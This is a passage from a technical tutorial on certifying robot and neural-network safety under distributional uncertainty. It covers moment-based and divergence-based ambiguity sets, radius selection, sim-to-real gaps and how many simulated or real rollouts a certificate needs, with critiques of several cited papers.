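A tester rarely knows a mean or a variance exactly. For one margin, Cantelli's bound falls as the mean rises and grows with the variance, so the tester enters the lowest plausible mean and the highest plausible variance. For several parameters, Delage and Ye (2010) introduced the standard set of plausible distributions in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*. The number γ₁ limits the squared Mahalanobis distance between the true mean and the estimate, and γ₂ limits the spread to γ₂ times the estimated covariance. *Convergence and Bound Computation for Chance Constrained Distributionally Robust Models* (2024) points out that this spread is measured around the estimated mean, not the true one, so a shift in the mean uses up part of the allowance for variance.

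With γ₁ = 0.01, the robot's true mean clearance may be up to a tenth of a standard deviation (1.2 cm) lower than estimated. With γ₂ = 1.2, the average squared deviation may be up to 20% larger than estimated. Together, these allowances raise the worst case from 3.8% to 4.7%.

*Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (2026) applies ranges of this kind to the probability that a system stays safe for a fixed number of steps. In a small example with one uncertain quantity, widening the ranges never lowered the worst case and barely increased computation time, although, according to the paper, computation time will probably matter for larger systems.

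### The average of the worst runs

Solvers have difficulty with limits on a failure probability because the outcome jumps from pass to fail. Let the loss L be minus the margin, so that a positive loss is a failure. Conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst share ε of runs, changes gradually. If this average is at most zero, no more than a share ε of runs can fail.

The worst-case conditional value-at-risk is the highest such average over the whole set. It equals the smallest value, over all numbers β, of

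β + (1/ε) · (worst-case average of max(0, L − β))

The function max(0, L − β) is convex in the loss. When the loss is a quadratic function of the parameters and the set fixes their means and covariance, the whole expression is a semidefinite program. The known variance also keeps the average finite, so the tester doesn't need to assume a maximum loss, as Vincent and colleagues had to.

For a single margin, the worst 5% of runs average at least m − 4.36s, which is 7.7 cm for the robot. This bound reaches zero at m/s = 4.36, the same ratio at which Cantelli's bound reaches 5%. The two tests agree because the worst distribution puts its entire tail at one value, so the tail's average equals its edge. For a known distribution, the test on the average is stricter. With a normal margin, it requires a ratio of 2.06 instead of 1.645.

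### A test on neural networks

Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, applies this measure to networks whose inputs have a fixed mean and covariance but an unknown distribution. The method replaces each activation function, the nonlinear step in a neuron, with quadratic inequalities that the function always satisfies. It then combines these inequalities with the input condition and the safety requirement in one matrix. If that matrix has no positive eigenvalue, the output meets the requirement. The check can fail for a safe network, and the matrix has about one row per neuron, which limits the size of network the method can handle.

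Kishida's smaller network has 2 input neurons, 3 hidden neurons and 1 output neuron, and controls a system with two state variables. Kishida computed ellipses that bound the next state and found them identical to those from an earlier method that uses Chebyshev's inequality. At ε = 0.1, the input ellipse extends 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, whereas one containing 90% of a normal distribution would extend 2.1. The input ellipse is exact for the set, since a distribution with some probability at the centre and the rest on the boundary attains the bound. The inequalities for the activation functions may loosen the bounds further, but Kishida doesn't measure this.

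The larger network has 64 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and classifies small images of handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. Kishida drew inputs from six distributions with the same mean and covariance as the images of the digit 6. The margin is the score for "6" minus the highest other score. The last column of the table is m − 2s, the lowest possible average margin over the worst 20% of inputs, given the mean m and standard deviation s in each row.

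| Input distribution | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Share classified correctly | Average of worst 20% | Lowest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.1 | 1.1 | 100% | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Normal | 7.1 | 1.9 | 100% | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Lognormal | 7.4 | 2.4 | 98.6% | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Weibull | 7.3 | 2.3 | 98.5% | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Power law | 7.6 | 2.8 | 97.3% | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Student's t | 5.8 | 4.3 | 94.3% | −0.1 | −2.8 |

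The bound on the tail average is fairly tight for light tails and less tight for the heavy-tailed Student's t. All six inputs in the table have the same mean and covariance, but the standard deviation of the margin varies almost fourfold because the network is nonlinear. A tester who trusts only the moments of the inputs therefore can't take the margin's moments from a simulator and put them into Cantelli's formula. The worst-case calculation has to include the network, as it does in Kishida's method.

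Kishida expected the safety condition to hold for every distribution with these moments, but the Student's t inputs gave a tail average slightly below zero. The value is small enough that sampling error could explain it. It could also be because the matrix condition in this experiment concerns products of score differences and not the margin itself. Either way, the result doesn't support a claim that the worst 20% of margins average above zero for every distribution in the set.

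Earlier certificates for sets of input distributions were also loose. In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) verified how well a network separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones when the noise distribution is uncertain. They raised the guaranteed score from 5% to 23%, but random guessing scores 50%.

### When the moments are themselves estimates

Putting a sample mean and variance into Cantelli's formula can badly underestimate the worst case. Suppose a policy hits an obstacle in 6% of runs and clears it by 62 cm in the rest, so it should fail the 5% test. In 29% of batches of 20 runs, no collision occurs, so the sample variance is zero and the formula gives a worst case of 0%.

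Stellato and colleagues extend a one-variable bound by Saw and others (1984) that accounts for sampling error. For one parameter and N independent runs, the probability that the next run lies at least λ sample standard deviations from the sample mean is at most about 1/λ² + 1/N. With 1,000 runs, a 5% limit requires λ = 4.52, close to the 4.47 required when the mean and variance are known. The required λ rises to 5.8 with 50 runs, and with 20 runs no value of λ is enough. The probability is taken over both the N runs and the next run, so the bound limits the average failure rate over batches of runs. An unlucky batch may still pass a policy whose failure rate is well above 5%. A certificate at 95% confidence needs ranges for the mean and variance that hold with 95% confidence.

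Delage and Ye showed how to set γ₁ and γ₂ from a sample so that the set contains the true distribution with a chosen probability. According to *Globalized distributionally robust optimization based on samples* (2022), their theorem assumes that no outcome lies beyond a known distance from the mean. Some such assumption is unavoidable, as it was for the average of the slowest deliveries, because a sample can miss a rare, enormous loss that accounts for nearly all of the variance.

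The sample variance from N runs is typically off by a fraction √((κ − 1)/N), where κ is the kurtosis. With 1,000 runs, this is 4.5% for a normal margin and 13% for one with a kurtosis of 18. With 50 runs, the latter rises to 58%. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has finite variance but infinite kurtosis, so the formula gives no limit on the error. Most samples from such a distribution understate the variance, because a few rare values supply much of it. Estimating a kurtosis limit from the same data doesn't solve the problem, because a fourth moment is even harder to estimate than a variance.

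Capping the margin at both ends solves the sampling problem, because a finite sample can bound the variance of a variable with a known range. The cap must leave the sign of each margin unchanged. Capping also removes information about how severe the failures are, which a conditional value-at-risk would otherwise include.

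## Setting the radius

The calculations so far used a fixed radius, but the choice of radius often determines whether a policy passes. With the same 1,000 rollouts, the delivery robot passes at a total variation radius of 0.02 and fails at 0.04. The tester therefore needs evidence to justify the radius, and the right kind of evidence depends on which errors the radius has to cover.

If the set surrounds the simulator's distribution, the binomial bound takes care of sampling error, and the radius only has to cover the difference between the simulator and reality. If the set surrounds the rollouts themselves, the radius has to cover both. Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, so the two parts add up:

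W(rollouts, reality) ≤ W(rollouts, simulator) + W(simulator, reality)

If a tester centers a set on the simulator but uses a radius meant for a set centered on a sample, the sampling error is counted twice. KL and chi-squared divergences don't obey the triangle inequality, so adding two such radii doesn't give a valid combined radius.

The set can also be centered on real measurements, such as the friction of 200 patches of the warehouse floor. The simulator's assumptions about friction then no longer matter, but errors in its equations still do. The radius has to cover sampling error and any change in the floor since the measurements.

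### Radii that cover sampling error

Concentration results limit how far a sample is likely to be from the distribution that produced it. Fournier and Guillin proved such results for the Wasserstein distance, and Chaouach, Boskos and Oomen (2022), in *Uncertain uncertainty in data-driven stochastic optimization*, turn them into a radius. Suppose the environment has *d* parameters, with *d* at least 3, and no parameter can leave a known range of width *w*. The order-1 radius that covers the true distribution with a chosen confidence is then

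r = K · w / N^(1/d)

where N is the number of samples and K depends only on *d* and the confidence level. Halving the radius takes 2^d times as much data, which is 8 times for three parameters and 1,024 times for ten. With a single parameter the radius shrinks like 1/√N, so four times the data is enough.

Chaouach and colleagues also give an explicit value for K. The next table uses it for 1,000 samples at 95% confidence, with every parameter rescaled to a range of width 1. The last column shows the largest possible distance between two distributions on that range.

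| Parameters | Data needed to halve the radius | Radius from 1,000 samples | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times as much | 1.75 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 32 times as much | 10.0 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 1,024 times as much | 141 | 3.16 |

In all three rows the set contains every distribution on the range, so the certificate is vacuous. The constants are conservative because they must hold for every possible distribution. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Haar Wavelet Ambiguity Sets*, Boskos, Cortés and Martínez (2022) build sets around a histogram of the data and acknowledge that their concentration results may overestimate the radii. But better constants wouldn't change the rate, which *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes as essentially optimal for covering the true distribution.

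Most certificates don't require the set to contain the true distribution. A set that contains it gives a valid worst case for every policy and every requirement at once, but a certificate for a single cost only needs a worst case at least as high as the true average of that cost. Suppose a delivery time has a standard deviation of 1 minute and changes by at most 20 minutes per unit of friction. With 95% confidence, the average of 1,000 runs is at most about 0.05 minutes below the true average. A radius *r* adds 20*r* minutes to the worst case, so a radius of 0.0026 covers this error, regardless of how many parameters the environment has.

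Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extends this reasoning to whole classes of losses. Optimisation needs this broader guarantee because the chosen decision isn't known in advance. Gao describes the result as the first guarantee for generic losses that holds at finite sample sizes and avoids the slow rate. With a suitable radius, the robust problem trades off the average loss in the sample against how steeply the loss varies, as in the 20*r* above.

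The guarantee for the smaller radius holds only for the losses it was designed for, and a ball that size usually doesn't contain the true distribution. Chaouach and colleagues note that the slow rate applies again when several problems share one set, as in model predictive control, where the controller solves a new optimisation problem at every step. For this situation, Boskos and colleagues recommend radii that cover the true distribution.

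The separate transport budgets described earlier for independent groups of parameters also make the set shrink faster as data are added. Each group gets its own ball, and Chaouach and colleagues show that the combined set shrinks at the rate of the largest group. With ten independent parameters, only four times the data is needed to halve every radius. For 95% confidence overall, each of the ten balls must hold with about 99.5% confidence. The centre of the combined set also changes to include every pairing of a measured friction with a measured parcel weight, so 1,000 measured pairs yield a million combinations. If heavy parcels arrive mostly in the wet season, the groups aren't independent and the set may exclude the real warehouse.

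A tester with one fixed policy can avoid concentration radii. If the robot never fails in simulations of 200 conditions measured in the warehouse, the binomial bound limits its failure probability to 1.5% at 95% confidence, provided that the simulator's equations are right. This works for any number of parameters, but sampling more conditions doesn't reduce the error in the equations.

### Model errors carried through the dynamics

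Engineers often know roughly how wrong a model is at each step, for example from fitting it to recorded motion. To use this knowledge, they have to work out how an error in one step changes the whole run. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis* (Micheli, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) does this for linear systems, in which the next state is a matrix times the current state, plus another matrix times the control input, plus a random disturbance. In system level synthesis, the engineer directly chooses how the controlled system responds to each disturbance.

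They assume that every recorded run starts from the same state, that the disturbance has light tails, and that the two nominal matrices are close to the true ones. In each matrix, the absolute errors in any one column may add up to at most a known amount *e*. From N recorded runs, they reconstruct the disturbances as whatever the nominal model can't explain. They then replay these disturbances in the nominal model under the new controller, which gives a sample of predicted runs. A ball around that sample contains the real distribution of runs, at the chosen confidence, if its radius is

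r = γ/(1 − γ) · D + κ/(1 − γ) · A

The amplification A is the largest total effect that a disturbance of size 1 can have on all later states and inputs. The number γ must be below 1 and larger than the model error *e* times A. D is the average distance between the recorded runs and the predicted ones, and κ is the sampling error of the disturbances. With a model error of 0.03 and an amplification of 10, γ is about 0.3, so the radius is 0.43 · D + 14.3 · κ. At the same model error, an amplification above about 33 would push γ past 1, and the formula would give no radius. A controller that damps disturbances quickly therefore has a smaller radius, for the same reason that it has a smaller Lipschitz constant.

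D is zero for the controller that recorded the data, because replaying the reconstructed disturbances reproduces the recorded runs exactly, including the effects of the model error. D grows as the new controller differs more from the old one. Model error therefore matters least when verifying policies close to one that has already run on the real system.

In the worked example, the system has two state variables and runs for 10 steps, the model error is at most 0.03, and 20 recorded runs are available. Micheli and colleagues drew 50 random model errors within that bound and tested each resulting controller on 100 new runs. The robust controllers always met a limit on the average of the worst 30% of runs. Controllers designed as if the nominal model and the 20 samples were accurate consistently violated it.

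The guarantee doesn't apply to this experiment, because Micheli and colleagues set the radius κ to 0.005 by hand instead of taking it from the theorem. In the theorem, κ shrinks like N^(−1/20), where N is the number of runs, because the disturbance has two components at each of 10 steps. Twenty runs reduce that factor only from 1 to 0.86, and halving κ takes about a million times as many runs. Micheli and colleagues suggest tuning κ by cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the data and checking on the rest. This can show whether κ is large enough for the sampling error, but it can't detect a disturbance that changes after the recording, because all the data come from the same period.

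Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, measure the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed random simulator one state at a time. For each state on a dense grid and each possible input, they run the simulator for one short step many times. They then fit a function that bounds the difference between the simulator's average next state and the model's prediction. To this they add one allowance for the finite number of repetitions and another for the states between grid points. The second allowance uses a Lipschitz constant estimated from data, and as described earlier, the true constant may be larger.

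Collecting data for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, took 8.7 hours, with each step run 1,000 times in the Gazebo simulator. A controller designed with the resulting gap function reached its target without a collision in all 1,000 test runs from one starting position. With an older gap function that did not account for the simulator's randomness, 44 of 1,000 runs ended in a collision. The reported guarantees are 95.95% for the TurtleBot and 93.8% for a pendulum.

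These percentages are the confidence that the *average* path meets the specification, not bounds on the collision probability. A robot that hits the left wall in half of its runs and the right wall in the other half can have an average path down the middle of the corridor. The argument also bounds the error for one state and input at a time, and the chance that the bound holds at every state along a run may be lower. The 1,000 collision-free runs are stronger evidence, since the binomial bound then gives a collision probability of at most 0.3% in Gazebo from that starting position.

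Sangeerth and colleagues also report an error probability of 0.84% for each position coordinate, but their formulas give 21%. They use Chebyshev's inequality with a variance bound of 0.007, a tolerance of 0.01 and 1,000 repetitions. One of the printed values may be a misprint, but as they stand they don't support 95.95%. The gap function is also very cautious. It allows a position error of about 0.11 metres per step, nearly all of it from the added allowances, although the model moves the robot by at most 0.01 metres in that time.

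They measure the gap between the model and the simulator, and assume that the simulator is close to reality. They plan to measure the same gap on a physical robot in future work. The TurtleBot has 441 possible inputs, so measuring the gap at a single grid point with 1,000 repetitions per input would require returning the robot to the same state 441,000 times. A physical version would have to use far fewer repetitions, and would therefore need much wider allowances or stronger assumptions about the noise.

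### Comparing real trials with simulated ones

A tester with access to the real system can directly measure the gap between simulated and real outcomes. Vincent and colleagues leave the choice of their radius α to the user and say that it "may be challenging". The radius limits how much larger the share of runs above any given cost can be in reality than in simulation. With a million simulated rollouts, the simulated share is practically exact, so the uncertainty comes from the real trials.

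The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality covers this uncertainty. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of *n* trials that stay below a cost exceeds the true share by at most

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

for every cost at once. To get a valid radius, the tester takes the largest observed gap between the simulated and real shares and adds ε. Even if the trials match the simulator perfectly, the radius is therefore at least ε. The next table compares this minimum with what the same trials certify directly if none of them fails, both at 95% confidence.

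| Real trials | Smallest radius they can support | Failure probability they certify directly |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0.159 | 4.95% |
| 100 | 0.122 | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.30% |
| 3,745 | 0.020 | 0.08% |

With 100 trials, the robust certificate for the delivery robot is 1.7% plus at least 12.2 points, or about 14%, so the robot fails certification, whereas it passes with the direct certificate of 3%. To reduce the radius to 3.3 points, the most at which the robot would pass, the tester would need almost 1,400 trials in perfect agreement with the simulator. The inequality gives such a large radius because it covers every cost threshold at once, including those near the median, where a sampled share fluctuates most. A reliable robot fails only in the tail of the distribution, where the fluctuations are small.

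The comparison also makes the radius look slightly better than it should. The simulated bound and the radius each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so together they guarantee only 90% confidence. For 95% overall, the tester can compute each at 97.5%. The simulated bound then rises to 1.8%, and a radius of 0.02 takes about 4,600 trials.

Measuring only the gap in the failure rate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the robot fails in 1% of simulated runs and in none of 100 real ones. The real failure probability is then at most 3%, so the gap is at most about 2 points. Adding that gap to the simulated bound of 1.7% gives 3.7%, which is worse than the 3% from the real trials alone. For one policy and one requirement, then, using real trials to set a radius gives a weaker bound than using them directly. Other methods combine real and simulated trials without a radius.

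*Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) proposes other ways to measure how well simulation agrees with reality for robot arms. One is the squared difference between the two success rates, which doesn't show whether a policy does better or worse in reality. Others measure how far simulated and real trajectories diverge, for example by the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that can be estimated from samples. These measures are useful for comparing simulators, but they don't by themselves bound a failure probability, because failure depends on a sharp threshold that trajectories can cross even when the average divergence is small.

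### Reusing a measured radius

Running 3,745 trials is justified only if the radius is used for several certificates. The inequality covers every cost threshold at once, so a radius for delivery times holds for a five-minute deadline, an eight-minute deadline and the time that 95% of runs meet, as long as the policy and the environment stay the same. This radius doesn't apply to collisions, which depend on a different quantity.

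Reusing a radius measured on one policy to certify another is riskier. Suppose the simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.30, the real floor has 0.25, and the robot brakes as hard as the floor allows. Under a slow policy that drives at 0.5 metres per second, the real robot stops 0.8 cm farther along than the simulated one. Under a fast policy that drives at 1.5 metres per second, it stops 7.6 cm farther along. If both policies plan to stop 5 cm from a shelf, only the fast one hits it. A tester who measured the outcome gap on the slow policy would find none, and would certify the fast policy with a radius near zero.

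The friction error is the same for both policies because it is a property of the floor. A radius on the conditions is therefore safer to reuse for another policy than a radius on the outcome. Reusing it still depends on the simulator modeling friction correctly at both speeds, and on the policy not changing the conditions, as a heavier or faster robot might by polishing the floor. Setting a radius on the conditions also takes more data, because the conditions have more dimensions than the outcome.

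A tester can check a reused radius with a few real runs of the new policy. If the radius is 2 points and the simulated bound is 1.7%, the real failure probability should be at most 3.7%. Three or more failures in the first 20 real runs would be strong evidence against the radius, since a policy that fails 3.7% of the time would produce that result less than 4% of the time. Confirming the radius takes more runs, because the tester needs 80 without a failure to show at 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 3.7%. Without any radius, 59 runs without a failure would have been enough to certify the policy for the 5% limit.

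Checking a radius against measured outcomes is useful only across a family of policies. Suppose a company has accurately measured the outcome gap for 19 versions of its controller and uses the largest gap as the radius for the next version. If all 20 versions are like random draws from one family, each is equally likely to have the largest gap, so the new one exceeds the radius with probability at most 1 in 20. But engineers rarely produce new versions at random. If they wrote the twentieth to drive faster than the other 19, the 1 in 20 bound is no longer guaranteed, and the company needs it most for changes like this.

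### The break-even radius

The tester can also report the break-even radius, the largest radius at which the policy still passes, to show how large an error the policy can tolerate. For the delivery robot, the tester finds it by setting the worst case to 5% in the earlier formulas and solving for the radius. To make the results comparable, the last column gives the largest constant bias that each set allows in one normally distributed sensor error, as a fraction of the error's standard deviation.

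| Measure | Break-even radius | Largest bias in one sensor reading |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.033 | 0.08 |
| Hellinger | 0.067 | 0.19 |
| KL | 0.022 | 0.21 |
| Chi-squared | 0.066 | 0.25 |
| Bounded ratio | 2.96 | none |

The Wasserstein calculation with λ = 20 gives a break-even radius of about 0.00165, which allows every floor to be slicker by that amount. Each break-even radius is computed from the 95% upper bound of 1.69%, so the true radius is at least as large with 95% confidence. The tester can compute it after seeing the data without a correction like the one for choosing among ten policies, because if the 1.69% bound holds, the worst-case bounds at all radii hold too.

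A KL divergence of 0.022 means little to most readers, but it corresponds to a sensor bias of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which an engineer can check. That bias depends on how many draws the set covers. If the sensor draws a fresh error at each of 100 steps, a constant bias adds to the divergence at every step, so the largest tolerable bias falls by a factor of ten, to 0.02 standard deviations.

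Hongseok Namkoong, Yuanzhe Ma and Peter Glynn study the same idea under the name of stability, which they define as the smallest change in the environment that makes a system's performance unacceptable. If KL divergence measures the change and *c* is the highest acceptable average cost, a standard duality gives

stability = max over λ ≥ 0 of [ λ · c − ln( average of e^(λ · cost) ) ]

where the average runs over the nominal distribution. For a pass/fail cost, the formula reduces to the two-outcome KL divergence and returns the 0.022 in the table. For a normally distributed cost, the stability is half the squared distance from the average to the limit, in standard deviations.

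The policy with the lowest average cost in the simulator is not always the most stable. Suppose deliveries may take at most 3.5 minutes on average. A policy that averages 3 minutes in the simulator with a standard deviation of 1 minute has a stability of 0.125. One that averages 3.1 minutes with a standard deviation of 0.5 minutes has a stability of 0.32, so it tolerates a much larger shift despite being slower.

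This quantity is harder to estimate from rollouts when the limit is far above the nominal average, because the best λ is then large and the average of e^(λ · cost) depends mostly on a few very slow runs. A sample without such runs makes the policy look more stable than it is. If very long delays are common enough that this average is infinite for every positive λ, the stability is zero, because an arbitrarily small shift can raise the average cost by any amount.

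To judge a break-even radius, a reader needs to know how large real shifts are. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which vision-based policies did 24–30% worse in reality than in simulation, and others in which changes in lighting and camera position lowered success rates by 30–50%. An outcome gap or total variation radius above the 5% limit rules out a pass, even for a policy that never fails in simulation. If the delivery robot steers by camera and its simulator is no better than the ones in those studies, no number of simulated rollouts can certify it this way. Its operator needs a more faithful simulator or real trials.

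A known shift larger than the break-even radius doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe. The wetter warehouse in the earlier example is a KL shift of 0.154, seven times the robot's break-even radius, but the robot fails in only 2.6% of runs there. For an observable variable, such as the share of wet floors, the break-even value (here 61%, ignoring sampling error) is more informative than a divergence.

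The break-even radius is misleading when presented as a radius chosen in advance. If a policy's simulated bound is below the limit, a search for a passing radius always succeeds. The search can show that the delivery robot is certified for a total variation shift of 0.033, but certifying it for the warehouse also requires evidence that the real warehouse lies within that distance of the simulator, which the search doesn't provide. A radius copied from a published experiment on another system doesn't provide that evidence either. It may have suited that system's noise, number of steps and units, but 0.01 in KL is a different allowance for one sensor reading than for a hundred. A tester who wants to announce a pass or a failure should therefore record the radius, the scale of each parameter and the evidence for both before running the rollouts that decide the result.

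## Budgeting simulated and real runs

Once the radius is fixed, a tester can calculate how many rollouts the certificate needs before running any. The radius uses up part of the failure limit. If the limit is 5% and the real failure probability may be 2 points higher than the simulated one, the tester has to show that the robot fails in at most 3% of simulated runs, which takes more rollouts than showing 5%.

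### The smallest batch that can pass

Let p* be the highest simulated failure probability whose worst case stays within the limit. A policy that fails this often gets through *n* rollouts without a failure with probability (1 − p*)ⁿ. The test may pass it with probability at most δ, so the batch must satisfy

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p*)

Vincent and colleagues give the same formula as the condition for their value-at-risk bound to exist. For a total variation set, p* is the limit minus the radius. For a KL set, the tester sets q = 5% in the two-outcome equation and solves for *p*. The counts below assume a 5% limit, 95% confidence and no failures.

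| Set | Highest simulated failure probability allowed | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|
| No radius | 5% | 59 |
| Total variation 0.02 | 3% | 99 |
| Total variation 0.04 | 1% | 299 |
| Total variation 0.05 | 0% | no number is enough |
| KL 0.01 | 2.5% | 119 |
| KL 0.05 | 0.81% | 369 |
| KL 0.1 | 0.27% | 1,114 |

A total variation radius of 0.05 uses up the entire failure limit, even if the policy never fails in simulation. Under KL, a policy that never fails in simulation never fails under any model in the set, so a large enough batch of failure-free simulated runs can always certify it. Beyond a KL radius of 0.05, each further 0.05 roughly triples the number of runs needed.

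The Wasserstein calculation works the same way. With λ = 20 and a radius of 0.0015, the distance term takes up 3 of the 5 percentage points. The tester therefore needs 149 rollouts that all stay at least 0.05 away from failure.

### Enough rollouts for a good policy to pass

These counts limit the chance of passing a bad policy, but the probability that a good one passes, called the test's power, can still be low. A robot with a true failure probability of 1% in simulation gets through 59 rollouts without a failure only 55% of the time, 99 rollouts 37% of the time, and 299 rollouts 5% of the time. Likewise, a robot that fails in 1% of real runs has a 45% chance of failing a 59-trial test for a 5% limit.

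The remedy is to run a larger batch and allow a few failures. The next table gives the smallest batch for which this robot has at least a 90% chance of passing.

| Set | Rollouts | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No radius | 153 | 3 |
| Total variation 0.02 | 436 | 7 |
| KL 0.01 | 676 | 10 |
| Total variation 0.03 | 1,271 | 17 |
| Total variation 0.04 | no number is enough | – |

A total variation radius of 0.02 adds 40 rollouts to the smallest batch but 283 to the batch with 90% power, because the test has to distinguish a failure probability of 1% from 3% rather than 5%. At a radius of 0.04, the highest failure probability allowed equals the robot's own, so the robot passes at most 5% of the time, however many rollouts the tester runs. More simulation therefore has limited value, since the robot's break-even radius was already 0.033 with 1,000 rollouts and would only approach 0.04 with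 unlimited rollouts.

Slightly enlarging a batch can also lower the power. With no radius, the test allows three failures in either 153 or 180 rollouts, but the robot passes 93% of the time with 153 and 89% with 180. The best batch sizes are the smallest ones that allow a given number of failures.

The tester has to choose the number of rollouts in advance. Someone who runs 59 rollouts, sees a failure and then extends the batch to 93, 124 and finally 153, applying the ordinary test each time, gets four chances to pass. A policy that fails in exactly 5% of runs then passes 10.6% of the time, about twice the stated error probability. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar objection to an earlier verification method that reuses one error probability across several stages of inference. It suggests confidence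 sequences, bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once. These let a tester stop at any time, but for a given number of rollouts they are wider than the exact binomial bound.

### Rare failures

The choice of set matters far more when the failure limit is stricter. If the robot may fail in at most 0.1% of runs, certifying it without a radius takes 2,995 rollouts with no failures. That number rises to 5,990 for a bounded-ratio set with *B* = 2, about 66,000 for a chi-squared radius of 0.02, and about 180 million for a KL radius of 0.01. With a total variation radius of 0.02, certification is impossible.

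Importance sampling is the usual way to estimate the probability of rare failures with fewer runs. The tester draws conditions from a distribution Q under which failures are common, then weights each failure by the probability of its conditions under the nominal distribution divided by their probability under Q. Averaging these weights over all runs, with successes counted as zero, gives an unbiased estimate of the failure probability under the nominal distribution, provided that Q can produce every condition in which the policy may fail.

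Suppose a robot fails only on very slick floors, which the simulator draws once in 1,000 runs, and it fails in 10% of those runs. Its failure probability is 1 in 10,000, so a plain batch of 1,000 rollouts would usually contain no failures. If the tester draws slick floors half the time, the batch contains about 50 failures, each given a weight of 0.002 to correct for the oversampling. The estimate is then typically off by about 14%. Plain sampling would need more than 500,000 rollouts to be as precise.

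The certificate doesn't improve in the same way. Only 500 of the 1,000 rollouts used ordinary floors, and even with no failures among them, the tester can rule out only failure rates above about 0.7% on those floors. Once the tester divides the error probability between the two kinds of floor, the overall bound is about 0.75%. A plain batch of 1,000 rollouts without a failure would have certified a bound of 0.3%.

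In general, a certificate has to allow for failures in the conditions that the tester sampled less often, so importance sampling helps only if the tester can prove something about those conditions. If a Lipschitz bound on the margin showed that the robot can't fail on ordinary floors, the tester could run all 1,000 rollouts on slick ones. With 100 failures, the upper bound on the overall failure rate would be about 0.012%.

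### Using the worst case to choose rollouts

The worst-case distribution shows which conditions the tester should sample more. Under an f-divergence set and a pass/fail requirement, the worst-case distribution approaches the nominal distribution restricted to failures as the radius grows, which is the ideal choice of Q for estimating the failure probability. For delivery time under a KL set, the worst case weights each run in proportion to e^(λ · cost), so slow deliveries become more common. Sampling from an approximation of that distribution makes the average of e^(λ · cost) in the stability formula much easier to estimate. The tester can use a pilot batch to find the approximation, then hold it fixed and draw fresh rollouts for the certificate.

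A single well-chosen rollout can lower the worst-case failure rate more than hundreds of random ones. Suppose the list of floor types is complete and a policy is known to pass on all but one, an untested type that the simulator draws in 0.1% of runs. The tester has to assume that the policy fails on this type. Under a total variation radius of 0.02, the adversary can move 2% of the probability onto it, giving a worst-case failure rate of 2.1%. If the outcome depends only on the floor type, one successful rollout there reduces this rate to zero, but random sampling would draw the type only about once in every 1,000 rollouts.

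Inatsu, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2021), in *Active learning for distributionally robust level-set estimation*, turn this idea into an algorithm. They consider a product whose performance depends on its design and on environmental conditions, which engineers can control during development but not in use. The algorithm aims to find every design that meets a performance threshold with at least a required probability under all distributions of conditions near a reference distribution. There are finitely many designs and conditions, and each simulation is resource-intensive.

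The method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the performance of untried combinations of design and condition, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It marks each combination as a pass, a failure or undecided. Counting the undecided ones as failures gives a lower bound on a design's worst-case pass probability, and counting them as passes gives an upper bound. The method next runs the simulation expected to confirm the most additional designs as acceptable, and it stops once it has classified every design.

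Inatsu and colleagues prove that the method converges and is accurate under stated conditions, and it outperformed existing methods in their numerical experiments. But unlike the exact binomial bound, the guarantee depends on the Gaussian process modeling the simulator reasonably well. If the robot's clearance jumps at a door sill, the model may predict a pass with high confidence on the wrong side of the jump. A cautious tester can use such an algorithm to look for failures and then certify the chosen policy with independent rollouts.

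### Choosing the best of several policies

When a tester deploys the best of several policies, as in the earlier example of ten candidates, Vincent and colleagues use the Šidák correction. For *m* policies and an overall error probability δ, each individual bound gets the error probability

δ′ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)

They tested the correction on a simulated Shadow Hand, a robot hand that had to move an egg to a target position and orientation. They generated 20 plans for an egg with standard density and friction, each a fixed sequence of actions over 100 time steps, then ran each plan 30 times with random values of both properties. For each plan, they computed an upper bound on the cost that 70% of runs stay below, with δ set to 0.2, and selected the plan with the lowest bound.

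Over 500 repetitions of this procedure, the corrected bound on the selected plan held at least 80% of the time, as guaranteed, but the uncorrected bound did not. With 20 plans, the formula gives δ′ = 0.011, so each bound has to hold with about 98.9% confidence. The bound is therefore the fourth-highest of the 30 simulated costs instead of the seventh-highest.

Correcting for the number of candidate policies adds few rollouts per policy because the required count grows with the logarithm of that number. With a 5% limit on failure probability, 95% overall confidence and no observed failures, each policy needs 59 rollouts when there is one candidate, 104 when there are ten, and 194 when there are a thousand. A total variation radius of 0.02 raises the count for ten candidates from 104 to 174.

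Engineers often run all candidates under the same random conditions so that no policy benefits from easier floors. Vincent and colleagues point out that the bounds are then no longer independent, so the tester has to use the Bonferroni correction, δ′ = δ/m. For ten policies this raises the run count from 103 to 104. Alternatively, the tester can use one batch to pick a policy and a fresh batch to certify only that one, which needs no correction. But if that policy fails and the tester tries the runner-up, the tester has to account for the extra chance to pass.

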